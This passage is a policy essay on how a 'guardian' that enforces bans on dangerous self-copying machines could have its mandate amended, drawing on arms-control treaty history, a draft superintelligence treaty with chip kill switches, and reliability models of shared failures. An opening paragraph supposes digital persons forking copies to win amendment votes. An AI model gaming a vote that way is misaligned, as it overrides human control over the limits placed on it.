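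General criteria may not work for digital persons (software with a moral claim to be treated as a person), if any ever exist. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for simulating societies of AI agents, gives its agents a constitution that they can amend with 70 per cent of all votes, and allows them to "fork". If forking produced full copies with votes, one supporter facing 99 opponents could make 230 copies and pass an amendment with exactly 70 per cent.

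Copies of a digital person that think alike add almost no evidence about whether a technology is safe, which is a reason to give them one vote between them. But once they have lived separate lives, their interests may differ, and sharing a vote would then be unfair. Counting digital persons and humans separately, and requiring both groups to approve, would stop copies from loosening the limits on their own. One digital person could still block every loosening by copying itself until it controlled the digital count. Making new copies wait before they could vote would slow this down but not prevent it. Nobody has tested any of these arrangements with real digital voters.

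### Revisions that should stay possible

Thresholds, tiers, voting rights, defaults, review intervals and counting methods should stay open to change, because the drafters can't foresee how the electorate or voting technology will develop. The guardian should refuse only changes that would leave people without a workable amendment procedure.

If people could never revise the amendment rule, they could still lift bans, but only while the original procedure worked. If that procedure required the approval of an organisation that later dissolved, the whole mandate would become permanent. Talmon and Shapiro (2021) warn that rules that are too hard to change can lead to revolt, but a revolt against a guardian would fail. The rule should therefore specify who can replace a body that no longer exists.

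A frozen rule could also make wrongful release more likely. If most of the world came to rely on a few AI advisers, there would be fewer independent opinions, and a two-thirds threshold that was once about right would become much too lax. Voters who noticed this would need a way to raise the threshold.

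## How arms-control treaties are amended

Arms-control treaties are the existing agreements most similar to a guardian's mandate. They ban particular technologies across most of the world, and each sets out who can propose an amendment, who can veto it, and what happens by default. Diplomats wrote these rules mainly to avoid binding any important government to a promise it had not made. Because the rules were not designed to balance wrongful release against wrongful retention, their thresholds are a poor guide to what a guardian needs. Governments' attempts to use the rules are more informative.

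The table covers the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and four others. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions everywhere except underground, and another convention protects nuclear material from theft. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban the weapons they are named after.

| Treaty | Who can start a change | Who can block it | Whom it binds | What has happened |
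|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Any party may propose, and a third of parties can force a conference | The United States, Britain or Russia alone, or half of all parties | Every party | An attempt to ban underground tests failed in 1991 |
| NPT | The same | Any of the five recognised nuclear powers, any party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or half of all parties | Parties that ratify | Never amended |
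| Biological Weapons Convention | Any party may propose | Half of all parties | Parties that accept | Never amended |
| Nuclear material convention | Any party may propose, and a majority can force a conference | A little over a third of parties | Parties that ratify | One amendment, adopted in 2005 and in force since 2016 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, main text | Any party may propose, and a third can force a conference | Any party that votes no, or half of all parties | Every party | Never amended |
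| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical annexes | Any party may propose | A little over a third of those voting | Every party | A few changes, including the addition of Novichok agents in 2019 |

Under Article XI of the Biological Weapons Convention, an amendment applies only to countries that accept it. A guardian could not use this rule, because self-copying machines would not stay in the countries that had accepted them.

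### Vetoes for the countries that matter most

An amendment to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty needs the votes of a majority of parties, including all three original parties (Centre for International Law, *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1963). It binds every party once a majority, including those three, has ratified it. In August 1988, six countries, among them Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending the ban to underground tests. Enough parties had requested a conference by late March 1989, and it met in New York in January 1991. The United States made clear that it would block any amendment (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*).

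The conference ended with a majority asking its president to consult on resuming work later. Britain and the United States voted against the request. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1991), one member put the vote at 75 to 2. The minister replied that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was a better place to discuss testing. Lord Kennet objected that the vote had been about whether to pursue a ban, not where, and Lord Mayhew suggested that Britain really wanted to test its new Trident warheads. About 116 countries had signed the treaty, so if all 75 had backed the amendment itself, it would probably have had a majority and only the vetoes would have blocked it.

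The vetoes that blocked a stricter ban belonged to countries that wanted to continue testing. Granting those vetoes made sense in 1963, because a test ban that the testing powers rejected would have achieved nothing, so they could demand a veto in return for joining. A guardian can enforce its mandate without anyone's cooperation, so this reason would no longer apply once it was running. It might still apply beforehand, because powerful governments could demand vetoes in return for letting anyone build a guardian.

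The NPT gives vetoes to more states: the five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board. The board has 35 members, most of them parties to the treaty, and normally includes all five nuclear powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any of its 193 parties veto changes to its main text. If each veto-holder had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a good change, the change would pass 86 per cent of the time with three vetoes, 17 per cent with 35, and about once in 20,000 attempts with 193.

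Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment passes if a majority of all parties vote for it and none votes against, but it takes effect only after every party that voted for it has ratified it. Only those parties can block it at that stage, by never ratifying, and if it takes effect it also binds the parties that abstained. Wider support can therefore make an amendment less likely to take effect. If each supporter independently had a 2 per cent chance of failing to ratify, an amendment with the minimum 97 votes would take effect about 14 per cent of the time, and one with 190 votes only about 2 per cent of the time. A guardian's rule could avoid this by requiring a fixed number of confirmations, whoever gives them.

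### Adding Novichok agents in 2019

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for technical changes to its annexes, and every change to its lists of chemicals must follow it. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, first evaluates the proposal. An Executive Council of 41 states then recommends adopting or rejecting it. If no party objects within 90 days, the recommendation stands. If any party objects, all the parties decide at their next conference, by consensus if they can and otherwise by two thirds of those voting.

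Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with one in Salisbury, England. Skripal survived, but Dawn Sturgess died after being exposed to the same poison in June. The chemical was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists.

On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled list. The Director-General completed the evaluation in 59 of the 60 days allowed, and the Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019. Russia called the proposal politically motivated and dissociated itself from the consensus without demanding a vote. No Council member had done this before, according to McLeish's *Use of novichok agents*. Russia objected on 9 April, a few days before the deadline for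 objections.

Russia had meanwhile made a rival proposal covering five groups of chemicals. The Council did not recommend it, because members disagreed about whether the fifth group met the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to that outcome on the same day that Russia objected to the Council's decision on the other proposal, so both proposals went to the conference in November.

The two sides then talked, and in September Russia dropped its fifth group. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019; *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). This was the first update to the lists since the convention took effect in 1997 (Kimball, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). The changes entered into force on 7 June 2020 (Costanzi Research, *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*), 600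 days after the first proposal.

The threat of a vote probably helped. In June 2018 the parties had adopted a different measure by 82 votes to 24 over Russian opposition, so Russia had reason to expect to lose. By compromising, it got four of the groups it had proposed onto the list, including one that Britain considered entirely unrelated to the Salisbury poison. Under the rule for amending the main text, Russia could have blocked all the changes with a single negative vote.

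A guardian could use a similar procedure for tightening, including the vote after an objection. The web draft on the site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out that vote. Bargaining would also need limits. It did no harm here because both sides were adding chemicals, but two governments that each wanted a dangerous exemption could trade support in the same way.

The 600-day wait to list the Novichoks was tolerable because the convention already banned the use of any chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so the Salisbury attack was illegal anyway. Chemistry World explains that listing them gave the OPCW the right to monitor them and the chemicals needed to make them. The wait therefore delayed some inspections but left the ban in force. This may not be true of a guardian. If it banned only what was on its list, anyone could build a newly discovered dangerous machine until the list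 was amended. A general clause like the convention's would help only partly, because it depends on what people intend to do with a chemical, and a self-copying machine could be catastrophic even if its owner meant well.

The light procedure is also fairly safe for loosening minor rules, because the main ban stays in place, and parties have used it this way. In 1999 they stopped requiring 30 days' notice before a laboratory could send another country up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic purposes. A change that took effect in 2005 let countries that joined late convert old weapons factories to peaceful uses after the original deadline and, like the earlier change, did not permit anyone to make a weapon.

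The convention does not allow the light procedure for changes to some rules, such as those on challenge inspections, which let one government demand an inspection of another's facilities. But if parties disagree about whether a change is technical, the conference that votes on the change also decides that question. A two-thirds majority could therefore call a major change technical and avoid a single party's veto, which is another form of the two-step loophole.

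### Eleven years to protect nuclear material

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took effect in 1987. According to the IAEA, it covered nuclear material for peaceful uses during international transport but not at power stations or in domestic storage. Several parties called for an amendment in 1999, and the parties adopted one by consensus on 8 July 2005 to close this gap, as described in Mondaq's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*.

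The amendment then needed ratification by two thirds of the parties. Progress was slow until the nuclear security summits began in 2010. Nicaragua became the 102nd of 152 parties to join it on 8 April 2016, and the amendment took effect 30 days later, nearly 11 years after its adoption (World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016)).

Neglect seems a better explanation for the delay than opposition, since nobody had blocked the amendment in 2005 and ratifications picked up once heads of government took an interest. The number of ratifications needed also rose by two for every three countries that joined the old convention, because the threshold was two thirds of the current membership.

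The amendment could have taken effect in about nine months if silence had counted as consent, as it does in the Chemical Weapons Convention's light procedure. The comparison is a little unfair, because ratification gives governments time to pass the laws they often need to carry out a treaty. Under a guardian, a new limit would work without new laws, so waiting for ratifications would be useful only as a chance to reconsider the decision. That could justify years of delay before loosening a limit, but rarely before a tightening that everyone has already approved.

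### A planned loosening that nobody can use

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids any nuclear explosion, including peaceful ones. Engineers once hoped to dig canals and release trapped gas with nuclear explosives, and the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred for such purposes. Banning them was contentious enough to get its own chapter in UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations. China had wanted an exemption and settled for a clause in Article VIII under which the parties could permit peaceful explosions later:

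1. Ten years after the treaty takes effect, the parties hold a review conference, unless a majority decides otherwise.
2. Any single party can require the conference to consider permitting underground explosions for peaceful purposes.
3. If the conference agrees by consensus that they may be permitted, it starts work at once on an amendment.
4. The amendment must rule out any military benefit from the explosions.
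5. The parties then vote under the ordinary amendment rule, which requires a majority in favour and no votes against. Every party that voted yes must also ratify.

This procedure is the nearest thing in arms control to a planned loosening of a ban on a dangerous technology. One country can put the question on the agenda of a review, even if a majority would rather ignore it. The procedure also separates the decision in principle from the drafting, so nobody has to negotiate a detailed text before knowing whether the idea has any chance. A guardian's amendment rule could copy both features.

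The condition about military benefit is much less useful, because it may be impossible to meet, in which case the procedure China obtained could never lead to permission for a peaceful explosion. An explosion that moves rock also tests the device that caused it. In 1963 George Ball, the acting US secretary of state, gave a similar reason when he explained that the earlier ban included peaceful explosions because they were hard to tell apart from weapon tests without additional controls. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion, but few other governments accepted that description.

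A comparable clause for self-copying machines could require proof that no machine can work without a chip from one factory. Engineers could test this, though they might fail to prove it. If the clause instead required machines to be incapable of harm, it would amount to a permanent ban, though it might look like a compromise. Drafters should therefore have to describe at least one result that would satisfy their condition.

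Nobody has used the CTBT's clause because the treaty is not in force. First, 44 named countries must ratify it, and nine still need to do so, including the United States, China, Russia and India. The ten-year wait for the first review has therefore not begun, although 179 countries have ratified the treaty. A guardian's reviews should be scheduled from a fixed calendar date, so that no one can postpone them by withholding ratification.

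### Other ways out of a treaty

Governments accept these rigid rules partly because they have other ways to escape a treaty they dislike, the simplest of which is to withdraw. In 2001 the United States wanted missile defences that its 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union forbade, and Russia would not agree to change the treaty. The United States gave six months' notice and left the treaty in June 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

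Governments can also break a treaty while remaining in it. The Salisbury attack was an example if whoever ordered it worked for a member state. Or governments can stay out from the start, as France and China did with the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

A new treaty can take the place of an amendment. In 1991 the United States and Britain blocked an amendment that would have banned underground nuclear tests, but five years later both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). They changed their minds more because the Cold War had ended than because of any amendment rule, but the option of a separate treaty made it easier to act on that change. The Outer Space Treaty has never been amended either, and governments have negotiated further treaties instead.

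Parties also sometimes change how a treaty works without calling the change an amendment. In June 2018, a vote of 82 to 24 gave the OPCW the power to identify who had used chemical weapons, according to Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018). A single no vote would have defeated the measure as an amendment, but as an ordinary decision it needed two thirds of the votes. Russia called it illegitimate and said it went far beyond the convention. McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* describes how Syria refused a visa to the coordinator of the new investigation team and how the dispute spread to the budget. The OPCW could keep working while governments argued about whether the decision was valid, but a guardian would have to treat such a vote as valid or void from the first day. Its rules would therefore have to define what counts as an amendment.

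None of these exits would be available under a guardian, so an amendment rule that seems tolerable in a treaty could be far too rigid for a guardian. Suppose that each year a country has a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping a mistaken ban through amendment and a 2 per cent chance of escaping it by other means. The ban would restrict that country for about 48 years on average. Without the other exits, the average would be 1,000 years, and the chance of escape through amendment would have to be 21 times as high to bring it back to 48. These rates are illustrative, and the argument is an inference from how treaties work, not a published finding about guardians.

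A treaty's exits are also dangerous, and closing them is the main reason to want a guardian. Closing them makes it less likely that restrictions will be wrongly lifted, but more likely that they will be wrongly kept. Designers who also copied a treaty's vetoes would strengthen both effects, probably without meaning to.

### AI treaties modelled on arms control

The draft superintelligence treaty that MIRI summarised in May 2026 has an amendment rule, and it comes closer to a guardian's situation than any existing treaty. Under the full draft by Scher and colleagues, any amendment agreed by the United States and China would bind every party. Other countries could recommend amendments, but those two would not have to adopt them.

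A country could withdraw from the proposed treaty with 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still respond with sabotage or military force. Scher and colleagues say these requirements go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's.

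Under this draft, a country could leave the treaty but would still be subject to the ban. That is a reasonable aim if superintelligence would kill everyone, but it removes the option that makes rigid rules tolerable elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite the NPT as having adapted through its review conferences without ever being amended. But the last three conferences failed to agree on a document, and NPT members also kept the right to leave and build the weapons it forbids, at the risk of sanctions, as North Korea did.

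The commentary on the earlier web draft attributes the NPT's rigidity to its requirement for a majority of all parties, but that requirement is much easier to meet than the draft's own rule that no party may object. The NPT's roughly 35 vetoes better explain its rigidity, since some belong to governments that benefit from the treaty as it stands. The later draft has only two vetoes, so good amendments should pass more easily, but a third country harmed by a mistaken limit would have no vote on lifting it.

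## Combining the procedures into one rule

The draft superintelligence treaty can be amended whenever two governments agree, so nothing would stop a mistake that both made. A guardian's amendment rule could instead require a proposal to pass several bodies in turn. The rule below does this by combining the procedures already described. It is an illustration with round figures, not a published proposal.

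| Step | What happens | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | At a review every 20 years, a citizens' assembly may propose loosening a ban | Year 1 |
| Report | A scientific panel repeats the main tests, and the proposal continues only if the panel puts the danger below a limit fixed in advance | Year 2 |
| First vote | Two thirds of all states and two thirds of the people voting must approve | Year 2 |
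| Second vote | After a five-year delay, both groups vote again with the same thresholds | Year 7 |
| Trial | Ten machines run in a sealed building for two years, then on one island for five | Year 14 |
| Confirming vote | Both groups vote once more, with the ban back in force | Year 14 |

If a proposal fails at any step, the ban stands until the next review.

Tightening has a faster route, in which a council of 15 can impose a ban immediately by simple majority. The ban lapses after 90 days unless a majority of states confirms it, and after two years unless majorities of both states and people make it permanent. The council may not repeat a lapsed ban without new evidence.

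### What four checks add up to

Four parts of this rule check whether a proposal is dangerous: the panel's report, the first vote, the second vote, and the trial with its confirming vote. The assembly mainly decides which proposals reach these checks. If each check wrongly passes a catastrophic technology 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, such a technology will pass all four on average once in 10,000 attempts.

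Reliability engineers seldom assume that backup systems fail independently. Many use the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components at once. If each of n checks misses a danger with probability m, the chance that they all miss it is about

βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ.

With β at 10 per cent, four checks all miss the danger about once in 100 attempts, a hundred times as often as independent checks would. Nearly all of this risk comes from βm, which stays the same however many checks there are. Two checks both miss the danger 1.8 per cent of the time, three all miss it 1.07 per cent of the time and four 1.01 per cent, so a fifth would barely reduce the risk.

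Extra checks continue to block safe technologies. If four independent checks each pass a safe proposal 80 per cent of the time, all four pass it only 41 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the mistaken refusals are shared, the figure rises to 44 per cent, because more of the refusals fall on the same proposals.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms. Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* compared hierarchies, where a project needs every level's approval, with polyarchies, where any one of several units can approve it. Polyarchies accept more projects, both good and bad. Their later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), worked out the best number of evaluators and the best level of consensus, given the cost of each evaluation.

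A guardian's rule could also require less than full consensus. Suppose a proposal must pass the trial stage but needs only two of the other three approvals. With β at 10 per cent, the chance of passing a safe technology rises from 44 to 73 per cent, while the chance of passing a catastrophic one rises only from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. This assumes the checks are equally accurate. If the panel judged danger much better than the voters did, letting two votes overrule it would be a mistake.

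### Where beta-factor values come from

Early values of β were largely expert opinion. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1987 method that weighted eight features of a plant's design, operation and environment, and gave values between 0.01 and 30 per cent. The international standard IEC 61508 instead uses a checklist of about 40 questions, which gives values of 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for the valves and other devices that act on their signals.

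Hauge and colleagues then reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports with staff from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, and counted how often similar components had failed from the same cause at about the same time. They suggested values of 11 to 20 per cent for the main groups of equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in an industry handbook. They concluded that earlier predictions for systems with backups may have been too optimistic.

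Even with these records, β is uncertain. Among 346 liquid-level sensors, 54 had dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had not detected. Thirteen of these failures happened in three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 per cent. Counting each event as only two failures gives 13 per cent, and a third method, which assumes the sensors work in groups of nine, gives 18 per cent.

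These numbers don't apply directly to assemblies and electorates. An installation has hundreds of similar sensors, usually tested every year, while a guardian's voters might make a few dozen decisions in a century. The basic model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component, but two of the three events above disabled only two sensors each. The model would overstate the danger if a misleading argument persuaded the voters but not the panel.

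Studies of human error suggest that β could also be much higher. THERP, a method used to assess nuclear plants, estimates how likely an operator is to fail at a task after failing at the previous one. If the usual chance of failure is k and the degree of dependence is a, the new chance is a + (1 − a)k. THERP sets a at 5, 14.3 or 50 per cent for low, moderate and high dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that these values have no documented technical basis, although analysts have used them for over forty years.

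Yang and Park estimated the degree of dependence from students operating a simulated nuclear plant. Their preliminary figures for eight pairs of actions range from about 20 to 100 per cent. Each figure comes from 12 to 16 attempts, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. Every listed pair had at least one joint failure, so the list may leave out pairs with less dependence. The same student performed both actions in a pair, whereas a guardian's panel and voters would mostly be different people.

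A panel and an electorate would work separately, but they could still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers, working separately, each wrote a program from the same requirements, and each program went through a million tests. In a passage quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. A follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), describes the individual programs as extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

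The chance that every check fails together also depends on how errors spread between them. If four checks each miss 10 per cent of dangers, and each is influenced only by the one before, with THERP's low dependence of 5 per cent, all four miss together about once in 3,300 attempts. With a β of 5 per cent, they miss together about once in 200, because a single cause can defeat all four.

Observation could not show which figure is right for a guardian. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. Designers would have to see a guardian stop about 30,000 catastrophic proposals, without missing any, to show with 95 per cent confidence that its four checks all miss such a proposal less than once in 10,000 times. Analysts of nuclear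 plants sometimes set a minimum probability for a string of human errors because they distrust very small calculated values. A guardian's designers should probably set a similar minimum for the chance that all its checks fail together.

They could also look for shared causes directly. Guidance from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, starts by identifying the relationships that could make one human failure depend on another. Hauge and colleagues describe a fire during which several emergency valves closed too slowly, apparently because air had got into the hydraulic unit that powered them all. They recommend treating such a unit as a separate source of failure instead of including it in β. A guardian's designers could do the same with any simulation that both the panel and the voters relied on.

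### Three cases

Suppose engineers develop a safe self-copying machine that repairs undersea cables, but few people care about it. The engineers finish midway between reviews, so they wait ten years for the next one. The assembly and the panel approve, and the first vote takes place in year 12. Only 150 of the 193 states take part, and 120 of them vote yes. That is 80 per cent of those present, but the rule requires 129 yes votes, so the proposal fails. Because so few states took part, the proposal has to wait for the review in year 30. It wins this time and passes the confirming vote in year 44, two decades later than if it had won the first vote.

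Counting only the states that vote, as long as at least half do, would have prevented this failure. But if just 97 states voted, 65 of them could meet the double majority's requirement for states. This lower requirement would be better suited to machines that could do limited damage than to ones that could kill everyone.

In the second case, a catastrophic machine has wide support. A review falls during a famine, and 80 per cent of people want machines that make fertiliser from rock. The panel misses the danger, and the first vote passes in year 2. If the famine ends in year 4 and support falls to 60 per cent, the proposal fails the second vote in year 7.

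If people support the machines because they trust a faulty simulation, their support may be unchanged five years later. The second vote would then pass too, and the trial would begin. A near-miss on the island in year 10 would end the trial and keep the ban in place. But if the danger appears only when thousands of machines interact, the trial won't reveal it, the confirming vote will pass, and the rule will allow the release of a catastrophic technology in year 14.

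The third case is an urgent new danger. Someone publishes a design for a self-copying machine that gathers 85 per cent of each copy's mass from its surroundings, below the ban's 90 per cent threshold. The council lowers the threshold to 50 per cent. If the council takes three days to act, and someone built one machine at the start and the number has doubled daily, the guardian has eight machines to find. States confirm the wider ban within 90 days, and the two separate majorities make it permanent within two years.

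A ban prompted by a false alarm lasts 90 days if states refuse to confirm it, and up to two years if they confirm it but voters don't make it permanent. Lifting a permanent ban takes at least 14 years from the next review, which could be almost 20 years away. For technologies that could do only limited damage, the rule could let a simple majority lift any new ban during its first ten years.

### Strict, moderate and lenient versions

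The rule above is the moderate version in the next table. The lenient version keeps only the assembly, the panel and one vote. The strict version adds a second panel and a wider ten-year trial with its own confirming vote. Each check passes 10 per cent of catastrophic technologies and 80 per cent of safe ones, and β is 10 per cent for both kinds of mistake. The assembly always puts a proposal forward, and attempts are independent.

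| Version | Checks | Years to approve | Years between attempts | Chance of releasing a catastrophic technology in a century | Average years a safe technology stays under the ban | Chance that a safe technology is still under the ban after a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 2 | 5 | 30% | 5 | Almost 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 14 | 20 | 5% | 37 | 5% |
| Strict | 6 | 24 | 25 | 4% | 63 | 24% |

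The strict version keeps safe technologies under the ban 26 years longer than the moderate one, but lowers the chance of a wrongful release by only one percentage point. Almost all of that reduction comes from holding four attempts instead of five, rather than from the two extra checks.

The number of attempts also explains much of the lenient version's risk. Doubling the checks to four while still making an attempt every five years would cut the chance of a wrongful release from 30 to 18 per cent. Keeping two checks but making an attempt only every 20 years would cut it to 9 per cent.

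Choosing between the versions requires weighing the two errors. The next table assumes a 10 per cent chance that the technology is catastrophic and measures losses in years of the benefit that a safe version would bring. The last column shows the loss if the ban stays for the whole century. The lowest loss in each row is in bold.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Shared failures (β) | Dangers each check misses | Lenient | Moderate | Strict | Ban stays |
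|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10% | 10% | **35** | 38 | 60 | 90 |
| 10,000 years | 10% | 10% | 309 | **83** | 96 | 90 |
| 10,000 years | 20% | 10% | 417 | 127 | 131 | **90** |
| 10,000 years | 10% | 1% | **26** | 38 | 60 | 90 |
| 100,000 years | 10% | 10% | 3,053 | 527 | 451 | **90** |
| 100,000 years | 0% | 10% | 1,825 | **41** | 60 | 90 |

The size of the catastrophe has the largest effect. If it would destroy 1,000 years of benefit, the lenient version is slightly better than the moderate one, but at 10,000 years the lenient version is by far the worst choice. The probability of danger has much the same effect, because the model multiplies the two. A 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 years therefore gives nearly the same ranking as a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000.

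When the possible catastrophe is large, β determines whether people should have a procedure for loosening the ban at all. If a catastrophe would mean losing 10,000 years of benefit, β must be below about 12 per cent for the moderate version to be better than keeping the ban. Most of the values Hauge and colleagues suggested for oil and gas equipment are at or above that level. If the loss would be 100,000 years of benefit, the moderate version does very well with fully independent checks and very badly when a tenth of failures are shared.

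The strict version is never the best choice in the table, because wherever it beats the moderate version, keeping the ban for the century is better than both. Designers worried about a very large catastrophe would therefore gain more from giving the panel and the voters separate sources of evidence than from adding more checks.

The ranking also depends on whether shared mistakes persist. In the model, each attempt brings a new chance of a shared mistake. If a single flaw in scientists' understanding either misled everyone throughout the century or misled nobody, the moderate version's chance of a wrongful release would be about 1 per cent instead of 5. The moderate version would then be clearly better than keeping the ban if a catastrophe would destroy 10,000 years of benefit, with an expected loss of about 44 years instead of 83.
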